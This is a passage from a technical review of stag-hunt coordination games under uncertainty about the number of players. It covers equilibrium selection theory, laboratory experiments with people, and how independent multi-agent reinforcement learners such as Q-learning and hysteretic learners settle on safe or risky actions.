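This middle range has a third equilibrium, in which each undecided person subscribes with the critical probability, (6.414 − n)/(5n). This probability falls from 1 at the bottom of the range to 0.44 at n = 2 and 0.12 at n = 4, so a larger expected population makes subscribing easier to justify. Without enthusiasts, the middle range has no upper end, and staying out remains an equilibrium in any population.

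Game theorists often discard equilibria that do not survive small mistakes by the players. De Sinopoli and colleagues found that all three equilibria here pass the relevant test, so none can be discarded this way.

### A rough idea of the population size

De Sinopoli and colleagues get a single answer by making players slightly unsure of n, the average number of players. They draw n uniformly from a wide interval and give each player a private signal within a small distance ε of the true value. The actual number of players still follows a Poisson distribution with mean n, so players are uncertain about both the average and how many turn up.

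They prove that this game has essentially one equilibrium. Undecided players take the safe action (staying out) if their signal is below a certain cutoff and the risky action (subscribing) if it is above. The proof requires that a player stays out when their signal is clearly below 1.069 and subscribes when it is clearly above 6.414, whatever the others do.

To find the cutoff, suppose everyone uses the same one and your signal falls exactly on it. Undecided people with higher signals subscribe, and those with lower signals stay out. Since every n was equally likely to begin with, you can't tell from your signal whether you rank high or low among the others. If two other undecided people are active, the number with higher signals is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. If y others are active, each number from 0 to y has probability 1/(y + 1).

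This uniform belief about rank is the same at every cutoff, but the expected number of people rises with the cutoff. With more people, it is more likely that enough of them have higher signals. The risky action's payoff to the player at the cutoff therefore rises steadily with the cutoff, so it can equal the safe payoff at only one cutoff.

As the noise shrinks, the chance that this player finds no other subscriber approaches

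e^(−n/7) × (1 − e^(−5n/7)) / (5n/7).

The first factor is the chance that no enthusiast is present, and the rest is the chance that there is no undecided person with a higher signal. At n = 2 these are 0.751 and 0.532. Their product is 0.400, so subscribing yields 0.6. Staying out yields the same, so the cutoff is about 2.

The selected equilibrium is sometimes the worse one. At an expected population of n = 1.9, a subscriber would earn 0.80 on average if all undecided agents subscribed, but they stay out and earn 0.6. This coordination failure occurs at every expected population between 1.069 and 2.

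De Sinopoli and colleagues also calculated how the cutoff moves when one feature of the example changes. The table takes those cutoffs and the original range from their work, and the other figures were calculated for this report. The last column gives the value of n at which idealised learners switch if they start by choosing at random and receive no signal.

| Version of the platform example | Only safe below | Selected cutoff | Only risky above | Learners without signals switch at |
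|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.07 | 2.00 | 6.41 | 1.83 |
| Safe payoff of 0.7 instead of 0.6 | 1.40 | 2.71 | 8.43 | 2.41 |
| Enthusiasts two in seven, undecided four in seven | 1.07 | 1.67 | 3.21 | 1.60 |
| Two other subscribers needed instead of one | 2.36 | 4.44 | 14.16 | 4.04 |

The selected cutoff is much closer to the lower end of the range than to the upper end, and it is close to the point where the learners switch. Both the cutoff and the switching point come from averaging over what the undecided might do. The player on the cutoff treats every share of willing people, from none to all, as equally likely, while the learners initially face a share of one half. In these four cases, the spread of possible shares makes the player on the cutoff slightly more cautious.

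Whether there are any enthusiasts matters more than how many there are. If the enthusiasts in the original example became undecided, the cutoff would rise only from 2.0 to about 2.6, but staying out would then be an equilibrium at any population size. To cover this case, De Sinopoli and colleagues add a small share of enthusiasts, let the noise vanish, and only then let the share vanish. If one agent in a thousand is an enthusiast, the expected population must exceed 916 before subscribing is the better choice whatever the undecided agents do. With this order of limits, players deciding whether two or three people are enough must therefore regard an expected population of more than 916 as possible, and must know that the others do as well.

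The same model covers a protest that may turn into a riot. Rioters win if enough people join and face arrest otherwise, while going home is the safe action. A few activists will riot whatever happens, and the undecided protesters join once they expect a large enough crowd.

### When safe players do the damage

Group size has the opposite effect if the risky payoff depends on how few agents play safe, as it does under unanimity. De Sinopoli and colleagues show that their argument still works when sceptics replace the enthusiasts. Only the risky equilibrium exists when the expected population is small, and only the safe one exists when it is large, because a large population probably contains a sceptic. For expected populations between these extremes, noisy signals lead agents to take the risky action below a cutoff and the safe action above it.

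With the platform's proportions, a safe payoff of 0.4 and a risky action that succeeds only if no other agent plays safe, the equations are the same as for the original platform with the two actions swapped. Only the risky equilibrium exists below 1.069 and only the safe one above 6.414, and the cutoff is again about 2.

De Sinopoli and colleagues adapted their conspirators example from a game that Ehud Kalai based on American racketeering trials. Denying the crime gives a payoff of 1 if nobody confesses and −5 if anyone does, while confessing gives 0. Denial is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that nobody else confesses is above 5/6. With the platform's proportions, a conspirator should confess unless the expected number of others under questioning is below about 0.37.

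The selection argument also works when the safe payoff varies with the number of agents taking the risky action, provided that the advantage of the risky action never shrinks as more agents take it. Games with free-riding can violate this condition, because once the quota is full, another contribution adds nothing and lowers the contributor's payoff.

### Why private signals select an equilibrium and randomness alone does not

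De Sinopoli and colleagues adapted their argument from the theory of global games, in which players observe the payoffs with a little private noise. Carlsson and van Damme introduced the approach for two players and extended it to stag hunts with any known number of players.

In their version, the players are unsure of the safe payoff. In Rousseau's terms, this is the number of hares in the forest, and each hunter estimates it by looking around. Suppose that the stag hunt needs every hunter and pays 1 if it succeeds. The argument then runs as follows:

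1. A hunter whose estimate is above 1 goes after hares, because they are worth more than a share of the stag.
2. A hunter whose estimate is slightly below 1 would prefer the stag if the others stayed. But some other hunter has probably made an estimate above 1 and will leave, so this hunter leaves too.
3. A hunter with a slightly lower estimate knows that others may be in the position just described and will leave. The same reasoning applies to the next lower estimate, and so on.

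A matching chain starts from the other end, where hares have a negative payoff and everyone stays on the stag. The two chains meet at the payoff the risky action would have if every possible number of other hunters on the stag, from none to all, were equally likely. With N hunters under unanimity, this is 1/N, which gives the 0.33 among the four switching points for three agents. For a quota of m, it is (N − m + 1)/N, or 0.5 with four agents and a quota of three. At a safe payoff of 0.4, four agents who are always present should therefore take the risky action under that quota and the safe action under unanimity, where the switch comes at 0.25.

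This reasoning extends to random attendance. The following figures are original calculations for four potential agents who are each active with probability q and observe the safe payoff with slight noise. Under the quota of three, the chains meet at a safe payoff of q² − q³/2, which is 0.5 when everyone is active and 0.384 at q = 0.8. At a safe payoff of 0.4, the selected equilibrium therefore changes from risky to safe as q falls past 0.825, while learners that start at random switch to safe at 0.866. Under unanimity, the chains meet at (1 − (1 − q)⁴)/(4q), which rises from 0.25 as q falls from 1 and passes 0.4 at about q = 0.61. At the same safe payoff of 0.4, the risky equilibrium is selected below that value of q, but learners that start at random switch to risky only when q falls to 0.53.

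In van Damme and Carlsson's result, any noise, however slight, leaves only one of the two equilibria that exist without it. A hunter may know the number of hares almost exactly, and know that the others do too, yet be unable to rule out that someone thinks that someone thinks that hares are worth more than the stag. Economists call a fact common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Private noise keeps the number of hares from being common knowledge, so a hunter who sees only a few hares has to consider what hunters would do in a forest full of them.

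Van Damme and Carlsson's variant, in which tempting hares appear independently to each hunter, has just as much randomness but does not select a single equilibrium. When hares are rare enough, the hunters can sustain the hunt, but everyone always leaving is also an equilibrium. A hunter who sees no hare learns nothing about what the others have seen, so the chain of doubt cannot start. Van Damme and Carlsson connect this to John Harsanyi's theorem that, in almost any game, independent random disturbances to the payoffs can support every equilibrium. Such disturbances therefore give no grounds for preferring one.

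Random attendance works like the independent hares if everybody knows its distribution. An active agent in a Poisson game with a known average learns only that it is active, which every other active agent learns too. It should match the others whether they all take the risky action or all play safe. Signals about n work differently because they vary between players and are correlated. A high signal means that the others probably received high signals as well, and at some signals one action is best regardless of what the others do.

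Van Damme and Carlsson argue that the choice between correlated and independent noise depends on the situation. Independent noise fits agents that are either present or absent and do not know who else is present. Correlated noise fits agents that each see a rough indication of how busy a shared system is. These agents also hold slightly different beliefs about how many agents are active.

Both selection theorems require players to know the payoffs, the range of possible values and how the noise arises, to know that the others know all this, and to follow the consequences through many steps. Van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau credited his hunters, who did not even think of the next day, with much less.

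Independent learners might still reach De Sinopoli and colleagues' cutoff without this reasoning. Suppose that learners in the original platform example see noisy signals of n and form a separate habit for each signal. If they start at random, they first learn to subscribe at signals above about 1.83 and to stay out below. For a learner whose signal is right on that boundary, in effect any share of the others may have higher signals. Subscribing then earns it 0.571 on average, less than the 0.6 for staying out, so it stops subscribing. The boundary moves up a little, and this repeats until the boundary reaches 2. This calculation assumes idealised learners, and no experiment has tested it. If the noise were very small, the boundary would move slowly, because only learners with signals near it have a reason to change.

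The range of populations in training also matters. If n varied only between 1.85 and 1.95, the payoff from subscribing would be slightly more than 0.6 at every signal from the start. Idealised learners would then all subscribe and keep subscribing, even at population sizes where the theorem selects staying out, so no boundary would form. The theorem applies to players who consider the whole range of population sizes, including extremes they may never encounter.

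### Players without a distribution

In all these results, players have some distribution over the number of others. In Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz's *Resource Selection Games with Unknown Number of Players*, players know only an upper limit on how many can be active, not how likely each number is. In a safety-level equilibrium, each player chooses the strategy with the best worst-case outcome for itself, given what the others would do if active.

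They apply this to players who choose between resources, such as servers or roads, that cost each user more as the number of users grows. The worst case is then that every potential player is active, so the players behave as they would in a game with the maximum number of players. If costs rise linearly and enough players are active, not knowing the number of players never hurts them, and it lowers everyone's cost unless all resources cost a lone user the same.

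Suppose one server has a delay of 1 when a single player uses it, another has a delay of 3, and each additional user adds 1 to a server's delay. Five players who know their number each choose the faster server with probability 0.75 and face an average delay of 4. If they know only that at most nine players could be active, they choose it with probability 0.625 and face an average delay of 3.875. Selfish players crowd the faster server because they ignore the delay they cause others, and preparing for a larger crowd spreads them out. Ashlagi and colleagues show that with k active players, the average delay is lowest when the upper limit is 2k − 1, which is nine in this example.

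The benefit does not carry over to stag hunts, where the worst case depends on the success rule. Under a fixed quota of two or more, the worst case for an agent taking the risky action is that no one else is present. The risky action then guarantees a payoff of only 0, so all agents play safe, even if they are all willing and almost always present. The risky equilibrium could survive only if the agents knew that attendance would always meet the quota. Under unanimity, the worst case is full attendance, as with the servers. The agents behave as if everyone were present, and both equilibria remain.

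This pessimism comes from the decision rule as much as from the missing distribution. Ashlagi and colleagues also discuss minimax regret, an alternative proposed by Nathanael Hyafil and Craig Boutilier, in which a player minimises the most it could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose that the safe payoff is 0.4, that all the others are willing to take the risky action, and that an agent must pick one action outright. Its regret is 0.4 if it takes the risky action and too few others turn up, and 0.6 if it plays safe and enough do. The risky action has the smaller maximum regret, so the risky equilibrium still exists under this rule.

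Ordinary independent learners follow neither rule, because they learn from average rewards. To act like the players in Ashlagi and colleagues' model, a learner would have to know which attendance levels are possible and judge each action by its reward at the worst of them. Under a quota, it would then play safe even if all the others turned up and were willing to take the risky action in 99 rounds out of 100.

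## Experiments with people

Ioannou and Makris tested the Poisson prediction with 220 students at the University of Southampton. To their knowledge, this was the first experiment on a coordination game with a Poisson number of players. The experiment directly tests uncertainty about the number of players in a stag hunt, though each student chose only once.

### A prize that needs enough buyers

Each student received £12 and could either keep it or pay a non-refundable fee towards a prize of £12.50. Those who paid got the prize only if their number reached a quota. Under a fixed quota, paying is therefore the risky action and keeping the money is the safe one. The fee was £9 and the quota 16 in the first version, and £10 and 15 in the second. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of filling the quota exceeds the fee divided by the prize, which is 72 per cent in the first version and 80 per cent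 in the second.

The students faced one of three conditions:

- **Number known.** They knew that 17 people were taking part.
- **Number uncertain.** A computer drew the number of players from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 17 and did not reveal it. Few students know Poisson probabilities, so Ioannou and Makris drew them as a roulette wheel numbered from 8 to 26 and explained that numbers near 17 were more likely. Students whom the draw left out kept their £12.
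- **Payoff uncertain.** They knew that 17 people were taking part, but the prize and the quota depended on a hidden number, about which each student received a slightly inaccurate private hint.

The experiment ran over the internet because people in a laboratory could see how many others were present. Timers on the screens limited distractions and left little time to contact other students. The table shows how many students took the risky action.

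| Condition | Fee £9, quota 16 | Fee £10, quota 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Number known | 16 of 34 (47%) | 18 of 34 (53%) |
| Number uncertain | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |
| Payoff uncertain | 15 of 34 (44%) | 16 of 34 (47%) |

An active student in the uncertain condition could expect about 17 other players, one more than in the known condition, so a shortage of players cannot explain the drop.

No session filled its quota, so everyone who paid lost the fee. Not knowing the number led nearly all students to choose the safe action, which was the right reply to what the others were doing. They therefore earned more on average when they did not know the number (£11.55) than when they did (£7.24). By an original calculation, paying £9 in a known group of 17 makes sense only if each of the others pays with probability at least 0.93, but only about half of them paid.

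Ioannou and Makris repeated the comparison with other group sizes. In groups known to have four members, with a quota of four, 7 of 16 students paid, compared with 1 of 16 when the group size followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of four. Their p-value of 0.019 for this difference is one-sided, and the two-sided value is 0.037. When players knew there were 19 in the group, between 42 and 47 per cent paid, compared with between 4 and 6 per cent when the number was unknown but averaged 19.

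### Changing the quota

Further sessions kept the £9 fee and varied the quota. Most had between 14 and 23 students, so the percentages are rough. The critical probabilities in the table were calculated for this report, and the shares of students who took the risky action come from Ioannou and Makris.

| Quota | Critical probability, number known | Took the risky action | Critical probability, number uncertain | Took the risky action |
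|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.78 | 59% | 0.81 | 43% |
| 14 | 0.83 | 53% | 0.87 | 29% |
| 15 | 0.88 | 53% | 0.94 | 19% |
| 16 | 0.93 | 47% | none | 5% |
| 17 | 0.98 | 18% | none | 4% |
| 18 | none | 0% | none | 0% |

In theory, the uncertain game has two equilibria for quotas up to 15 and only the safe one for quotas of 16 or more. The students' participation fell steadily as the quota rose, with no clear break between 15 and 16, where the difference was not statistically significant.

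The margin in the theory is also very small. At a quota of 16, if every active student paid, the quota would fill with probability 0.719, just short of the 0.72 needed to make paying worthwhile, so the expected loss from paying is about a penny. Ioannou and Makris chose these values to make the test hard for the theory, but 95 per cent of the students can hardly have kept their money just to avoid losing a penny. They probably doubted both that enough students were active and that the active students would pay. At a quota of 15 the risky equilibrium still exists, yet participation fell from 53 to 19 per cent while the critical probability rose only from 0.88 to 0.94. The differences at quotas of 13 and 14 are in the same direction but are too small for these samples to confirm.

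### Why the students kept their money

Ioannou and Makris suggest that people reason only a few steps ahead. In their model, level-zero players do not think strategically, level-one players expect at least nine in ten of the others to pay, level-two players assume everyone else is at level one, and so on. When the number of players is uncertain and averages 17, only level-one players pay, and players at level two or above choose the safe action. When the payoff is uncertain, level-two players may still pay if their hint is high enough, and so may level-three players at the lower fee.

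This explanation works only if level-one players are very optimistic. If they expected only that at least three-quarters of the others would pay, nobody from level one upwards would pay when the number was uncertain. If they considered every number of payers equally likely, nobody from level one upwards would pay in either condition. The model also fits the known-number condition badly. Under the same assumptions, everyone from level one upwards should pay in a known group of 17, but about half the students did not.

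The wheel may have contributed too. It showed the probabilities of different group sizes for an outsider, but a selected student should have expected a larger group. A calculation made for this report, which allows for this and for the wheel's stopping at 26, gives a 71 per cent chance of filling a quota of 16 if everyone pays, which is close to break-even. A student who used the wheel's probabilities unadjusted would get 63 per cent and conclude that the fee was more than a pound too high. The wheel also drew attention to small groups, which students in the known condition had no reason to think about. The experiment cannot separate these effects from a dislike of uncertainty.

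Private hints about the payoff made almost no difference, although the theory of global games predicted that nobody would pay, whatever hint they received. Ioannou and Makris mention that people may bring their own beliefs about others' payoffs into the experiment. Repetition may also matter. They cite two earlier experiments, by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels and by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, in which people who played such games many times moved close to the predicted equilibrium.

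### Large groups of known size

In Ioannou and Makris's experiment, group size alone had little effect. When students knew how many were in their group, about the same share paid in groups of four as in groups of 17 or 19, with a quota that rose with group size. In other experiments, large groups coordinated much worse than small ones even though everyone knew the group size.

The best-known experiment is by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990). Crawford (1997) describes and analyses it in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*. People repeatedly chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If everyone chose 7, they earned $1.30 each, but a person who chose 7 earned only 10 cents if anyone else chose 1. Choosing 1 always paid 70 cents. If people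 could choose only 1 or 7, the game would be a stag hunt under the unanimity rule.

In groups of 14 to 16 people, 31 per cent began with the highest effort and 2 per cent with the lowest. But after the third round, the minimum effort was 1 in all seven groups. When the same people later played in pairs with a new partner each round, 37 per cent began with the highest effort, and efforts then showed little or no trend.

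Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, pooled several experiments of this kind in which groups stayed together. The table shows each group's lowest effort in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

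Crawford attributes the difference between large groups and pairs to learning, since people's first choices were much alike in both. When people are unsure about one another, they choose different levels of effort. The lowest of fifteen efforts is usually below the lower of two, and everyone then adjusts towards it. This downward drift depends on the success rule. In groups of nine, payoffs depended on the median effort, so one person could not spoil the result. Every one of these groups settled on its initial median.

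Large groups can nevertheless coordinate if they grow slowly. Weber started with two players and added others over 22 rounds until there were twelve, following a schedule that everyone knew. In some sessions newcomers had seen the lowest effort of every earlier round, and in others they had waited in a separate room. Pairs did about equally well in both kinds of session. Once the groups had grown, several with informed newcomers coordinated above the lowest effort, some of them at high levels. No group with uninformed newcomers did, and neither did any of the five groups that began with twelve players. Everyone always knew the number of players, so coordination failed because of doubt about how the newcomers would behave. A learner that behaves randomly when it first joins a trained group creates similar uncertainty for the others.

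Kim and colleagues used their participation games to test a measure by Ehud Kalai, which rates an equilibrium by how many players can deviate before the rest want to follow. The measure accounted for the effect of the success threshold on whether everyone took part, but did not account for other features of the game that also mattered.

### The number of players as a source of doubt

Experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas test the effect of known group size more cleanly. A player in such a game can defect in every round or cooperate for as long as the others do. The choice between these two plans resembles a stag hunt, because cooperating is worthwhile only if the others are also willing to try it. Unlike in a stag hunt, a defector gains at first from cooperative partners.

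Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, had people play in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. They used the same payoffs for full cooperation, full defection, a lone defector and a lone cooperator at every group size, so cooperation was equally easy to sustain as an equilibrium. Cooperation still became less common as groups grew. They attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the other players will do.

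*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń et al., 2024) measured doubt about whether others would cooperate by the basin of attraction of always defecting, the set of beliefs for which that is the better plan. As Martínez-Martínez and Normann describe the design, groups had two, four or ten players, and cooperation succeeded only if all the others cooperated. Players in larger groups therefore need more confidence in each member, as in a stag hunt that requires everyone to take part. The measure predicted long-run cooperation well but was less reliable when players first met.

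Results from small groups may not carry over to much larger ones. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* reports on a bank-run game in which the behavior of groups of ten did not usefully predict that of larger groups when the action with the higher equilibrium payoff was risky enough. Group size was known in this experiment too. Under number uncertainty, players are unsure who is present as well as what the others will do, and only experiments that hide the number can measure the effect of this added uncertainty.

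### When one contributor is enough

Hillenbrand and Winter (2017), in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, hid the number of players in a game with a different payoff rule. In this game, the volunteer's dilemma, everyone in the group receives €10 if at least one person volunteers and nothing otherwise. Volunteering costs €4 or €5, so each person would rather someone else did it.

In the experiment, 438 participants each played once. Some knew that their group had three members. Others knew only that it was equally likely to have two, three or four members, or that it was equally likely to have one, three or five. Each participant chose how many of 100 balls in a virtual urn should be blue, and volunteered if a ball drawn at random was blue. The average probability of volunteering was 41 per cent when the group size was known, 53 per cent under the narrower uncertainty and 61 per cent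 under the wider one.

The direction of the effect agrees with the theory. A volunteer makes a difference only if nobody else volunteers. If each of the others volunteers half the time, the probability of this is 1 for someone alone, 0.25 in a group of three and 0.0625 in a group of five. The average over the three group sizes is 0.44, which is higher than the 0.25 for a group of three. A volunteer is more necessary when others are absent, whereas in a stag hunt with a quota, absences make a hunter's effort useless.

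Hillenbrand and Winter also avoided the problem with the roulette wheel. They drew one group size for a whole session and divided everyone present into groups of that size. Nobody was more likely to take part when groups were large, so the stated probabilities were the right ones for a player to use.

The details fit the theory less well. The theory predicted only a small increase from certainty to the narrower uncertainty and a larger one after that, but the first increase was clearer. The cost of volunteering had no detectable effect. People who thought it more likely that nobody else would volunteer were less willing to volunteer themselves, which is the opposite of how they would act to maximize their own payoffs. They seem to have wanted to contribute only if others did. Answers to a questionnaire suggested that uncertainty shifted people's motives towards helping the group, though Hillenbrand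 and Winter regard this as exploratory.

Volunteering is also the action with a fixed payoff in this game, €6 or €5 whatever the others do. Hiding the number of players therefore moved people towards the sure payoff in both experiments, which meant less cooperation with Ioannou and Makris's quota and more in the volunteer's dilemma. A preference for a sure payoff could have contributed to both results, but neither experiment was designed to test that.

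An earlier experiment by Winton Au, which Hillenbrand and Winter summarise, is closer to the stag hunt because success required more than one contributor. People moved in sequence, and uncertainty about group size reduced contributions. Some held back because they feared the group would be too small. Hillenbrand and Winter also cite a 2015 working version of Ioannou and Makris's paper as evidence that uncertainty has no effect, but that description does not match the published results.

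### From people to learning agents

Neither Ioannou and Makris nor Hillenbrand and Winter repeated their game. To do so, Ioannou and Makris would have had to redraw the prize each round and adjust the fee and quota to match, and they doubted that anyone could learn much in such an unstable setting. Both studies therefore show what people believe and prefer when they first face uncertainty about the number of players, whereas an untrained independent learner has no such beliefs.

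The large difference between the two conditions would probably disappear with learners. If learners started by choosing at random in the £9 game with the lowest quota, 13, the risky action would succeed in about 4 per cent of rounds with 17 known players and about 15 per cent with a Poisson number, by an original calculation. Uncertainty raises the success rate because an occasional large group fills a quota that a group of 17 rarely fills. Both rates are still far below the 72 per cent needed for the risky action to be worthwhile, so idealised learners would give it up in both conditions. For learners to behave differently in the two conditions, the critical probability would have to be below their starting point in one and above it in the other, as in the example with four agents and a quota of three.

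People also received the probabilities in advance, whereas an independent learner has to learn them from its rewards over many rounds, while the other learners are changing too.

Experiments with repeated play are a better guide to learners, but in all of those described here the players knew the group's size. They also did not learn from rewards alone. In Van Huyck and colleagues' experiments, players saw the group's minimum after each round and could work out which choice would have paid best. Crawford reports that a standard reinforcement-learning model, which adjusts choices directly in response to rewards, adapted about ten times too slowly to match them. The model did much better when modified so that each simulated player learned as if it had used the group's most successful strategy. Independent learners may well show the same downward drift in large groups, but its speed in people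 is a poor guide to its speed in such learners.

Some experiments deliberately prevent learning. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), people played a two-player stag hunt seven times with random partners and no feedback, so that experience would not affect a later part of the study. By contrast, *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination*, since published in peer-reviewed form, compares simulated learners with laboratory results from a repeated stag hunt.

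## Independent learners when the number of agents is known

If the same agents are active in every round, an independent learner does not need to be told how many there are, and the simplest learning rules do not take that number as an input. All its rewards come from groups of one size, so if it settles on the safe action, the cause is how the learners respond to one another, not uncertainty about who is present.

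### How a learner values the two actions

In Q-learning, the learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action a pays. After taking an action and receiving a reward r, it updates that estimate:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. In games with several steps, the learner also adds the discounted value of the situation it reaches, but this is unnecessary in a one-round stag hunt. The learner usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but in a fraction ε of rounds it explores by picking one at random. In independent Q-learning, each agent updates its own estimates and chooses its own actions in this way.

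In the game that pays 10 for joint success, 0 for failure and 6 for the safe action, a learner's estimate for the safe action settles at 6. Its estimate for the risky action moves towards 10 times the partner's current probability of taking that action. That value is 5 while both learners explore in every round. Once they explore in only one round in ten, a partner that prefers the safe action takes the risky one in 5 per cent of rounds, so the estimate falls towards 0.5. The estimate is accurate, but only because the partner has also learned to play safe, for the same reason.

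Bad luck can also stop a pair from coordinating after both agents have learned the risky action. If a learner's risky estimate is 9 and α is 0.1, each failure multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so four failures in a row bring it down to 5.9, just below the safe estimate. If α is 0.5, one failure is enough.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. Let p be the learner's probability of taking the risky action, set by a parameter θ through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After each round, θ changes by

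- η(r − b)(1 − p) if the learner took the risky action
- −η(r − b)p if it took the safe action.

Here η is the step size and b is the learner's average reward so far. An action becomes more likely if it earned more than this average and less likely if it earned less. If both learners start at p = 0.5, the average reward is 5.5. A joint success then raises θ by 2.25η, a failed attempt lowers it by 2.75η, and a round on the safe action lowers it by 0.25η. In general, the average change is

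ηp(1 − p)(10x − 6),

where x is the partner's probability of taking the risky action. The direction depends only on whether x is above 0.6, just as in Q-learning.

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, point out that this signal disappears at the critical probability but the noise remains. If x is 0.65, the risky action is better by 0.5 on average, but its individual rewards have a standard deviation of 4.8. The learner would have to average about 90 attempts to shrink the noise to the size of the difference, and its partner would probably have changed by then. Ganguly and colleagues also argue that a partner's exploration drives a pair just above the critical probability into irreversible collapse. However, the decline in their formula approaches the critical probability without ever crossing it, so random fluctuations would have to push the pair across.

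### Relative overgeneralization

Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralization. A learner judges each action by its average reward over everything the other agents currently do. An action that earns a fairly good reward whatever they do can therefore have a higher average than one that earns a very good reward only if they cooperate.

In larger groups, how bad the problem is depends on the success rule. The table gives original calculations for payoffs of 10, 0 and 6. The middle columns show the risky action's average payoff when all other agents choose at random. The last column shows how much each agent can explore, once all have learned the risky action, before the safe action becomes better.

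| Active agents | Risky payoff, quota of three | Risky payoff, unanimity | Exploration limit, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 45% |
| 4 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 31% |
| 6 | 8.13 | 0.31 | 19% |
| 10 | 9.80 | 0.02 | 11% |

Under a quota of three, six untrained learners already earn more from the risky action than from the safe one, so they should learn it without help. Under unanimity, ten untrained learners would see the risky action succeed about once in 500 attempts. Even if they learned to choose it, exploring in more than 11 per cent of rounds would undo that learning.

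### Optimistic and lenient learning

Early in training, a low reward often means only that a partner was exploring. Optimistic learners therefore give low rewards less weight. In the most extreme version, a learner keeps only the highest reward each action has earned, so one joint success permanently fixes its estimate for the risky action at 10.

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced in 2007, is less extreme. It uses the learning rate α when a reward is above the estimate and a smaller rate, β, when it is below. The risky estimate then settles at about

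10αx / (αx + β(1 − x)).

If β is a tenth of α, a partner that takes the risky action half the time produces an estimate of 9.1 instead of 5. The learner prefers the risky action once x exceeds 0.13, compared with 0.6 for ordinary Q-learning.

Lenient learners ignore many low rewards at first and fewer as they gain experience. For example, a learner might use only the best of every three rewards from an action. It would then estimate the risky action's value at 8.75 if its partner took that action half the time, and its critical probability would be 0.26. As the leniency fades, the estimate becomes an ordinary average, ideally after the partner has also learned the risky action.

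A hysteretic learner can do badly when its partner never learns to choose the risky action consistently. If the partner takes the risky action in 20 per cent of rounds, the hysteretic learner estimates the risky action's value at 7.1. It therefore keeps choosing that action and earns 2 a round, although the safe action would earn it 6. A lenient learner makes the same kind of mistake only until its leniency fades.

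Ganguly and colleagues claim that both methods help agents discover cooperation but not keep it when the partner is noisy. They tested neither method, and a calculation suggests that hysteretic learning does help agents keep cooperating. With β at 0.01, four failures in a row lower an estimate of 9 only to 8.6.

### Changing the learner's attitude to risk

Optimistic learning resembles a taste for risk, because both give more weight to good outcomes than a plain average does. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, make the attitude to risk explicit. Their agents value a random reward r at

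(1/β) log E[e^(βr)],

where E denotes the average and β is now a measure of risk attitude. For β close to zero, this is roughly the average reward plus β/2 times its variance. Agents with a positive β are therefore risk-seeking, and those with a negative β are risk-averse. When the safe payoff is fixed, their formula for the critical probability becomes

x\* = (e^(βS) − e^(βF)) / (e^(βH) − e^(βF)),

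where H, F and S are again the payoffs for success, failure and safety. For payoffs of 10, 0 and 6, it gives these values:

| Risk attitude β | Critical probability |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.88 |
| −0.1 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 |

Mohammadi and colleagues study a population whose members meet in random pairs. At each step, one agent revises its action, usually choosing the best reply to the current population and occasionally making a mistake. At β = 0, moving a population of 100 from the safe action to the risky one takes about 60 mistakes, while the reverse move takes only about 40. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave.

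Risk-neutral agents therefore end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium, here the safe one. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that sufficiently risk-seeking agents favour the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead, and that sufficiently risk-averse agents favour the one with the best worst case. In this example, the switch to the payoff-dominant equilibrium comes at a β of about 0.08, where the critical probability falls below one half. The theorem concerns the very long run, and 60 simultaneous mistakes could take far longer than any training run to occur. But learners that start at random should switch at the same β, so the theorem is still useful for them.

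#### A stag hunt on a grid

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, trained pairs of agents on a nine-by-nine grid. Before interacting, each agent picks up one of two kinds of resource by walking over it. The resource for the safe action lies near the starting points, and the one for the risky action lies in the corners. When the two agents interact, an agent carrying the safe resource receives 2 whatever the other carries. An agent carrying the risky resource receives 4 if the other carries it too, and 0 otherwise. Both agents then return to the start and repeat the process until 75 steps have passed.

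After 5,000 episodes, the less risk-averse pairs had settled on the risky action, with a combined return near 60 per episode. The more risk-averse pairs, which used the same method with different settings, had settled on the safe action, with a return near 20. Two risk-neutral methods also settled on the risky action, with returns in between. The experiment therefore shows that strong risk aversion can prevent coordination, but not that ordinary learners need a special attitude to risk to coordinate.

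The payoffs explain why ordinary learners did well. Gonzales and colleagues call the safe outcome risk-dominant, but both actions earn 2 on average against a partner equally likely to take either one. The critical probability is therefore one half, and neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. The longer walk to the corners makes the risky action somewhat less attractive than the payoffs alone suggest, but they do not measure by how much.

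Equilibrium selection also cannot explain the whole difference in returns. The reward for joint success on the risky action is twice the reward for joint safety, yet the return was three times as high. If nearly all interactions were between agents with matching resources, the cautious pairs must also have completed a third fewer interactions, even though their resource was closer.

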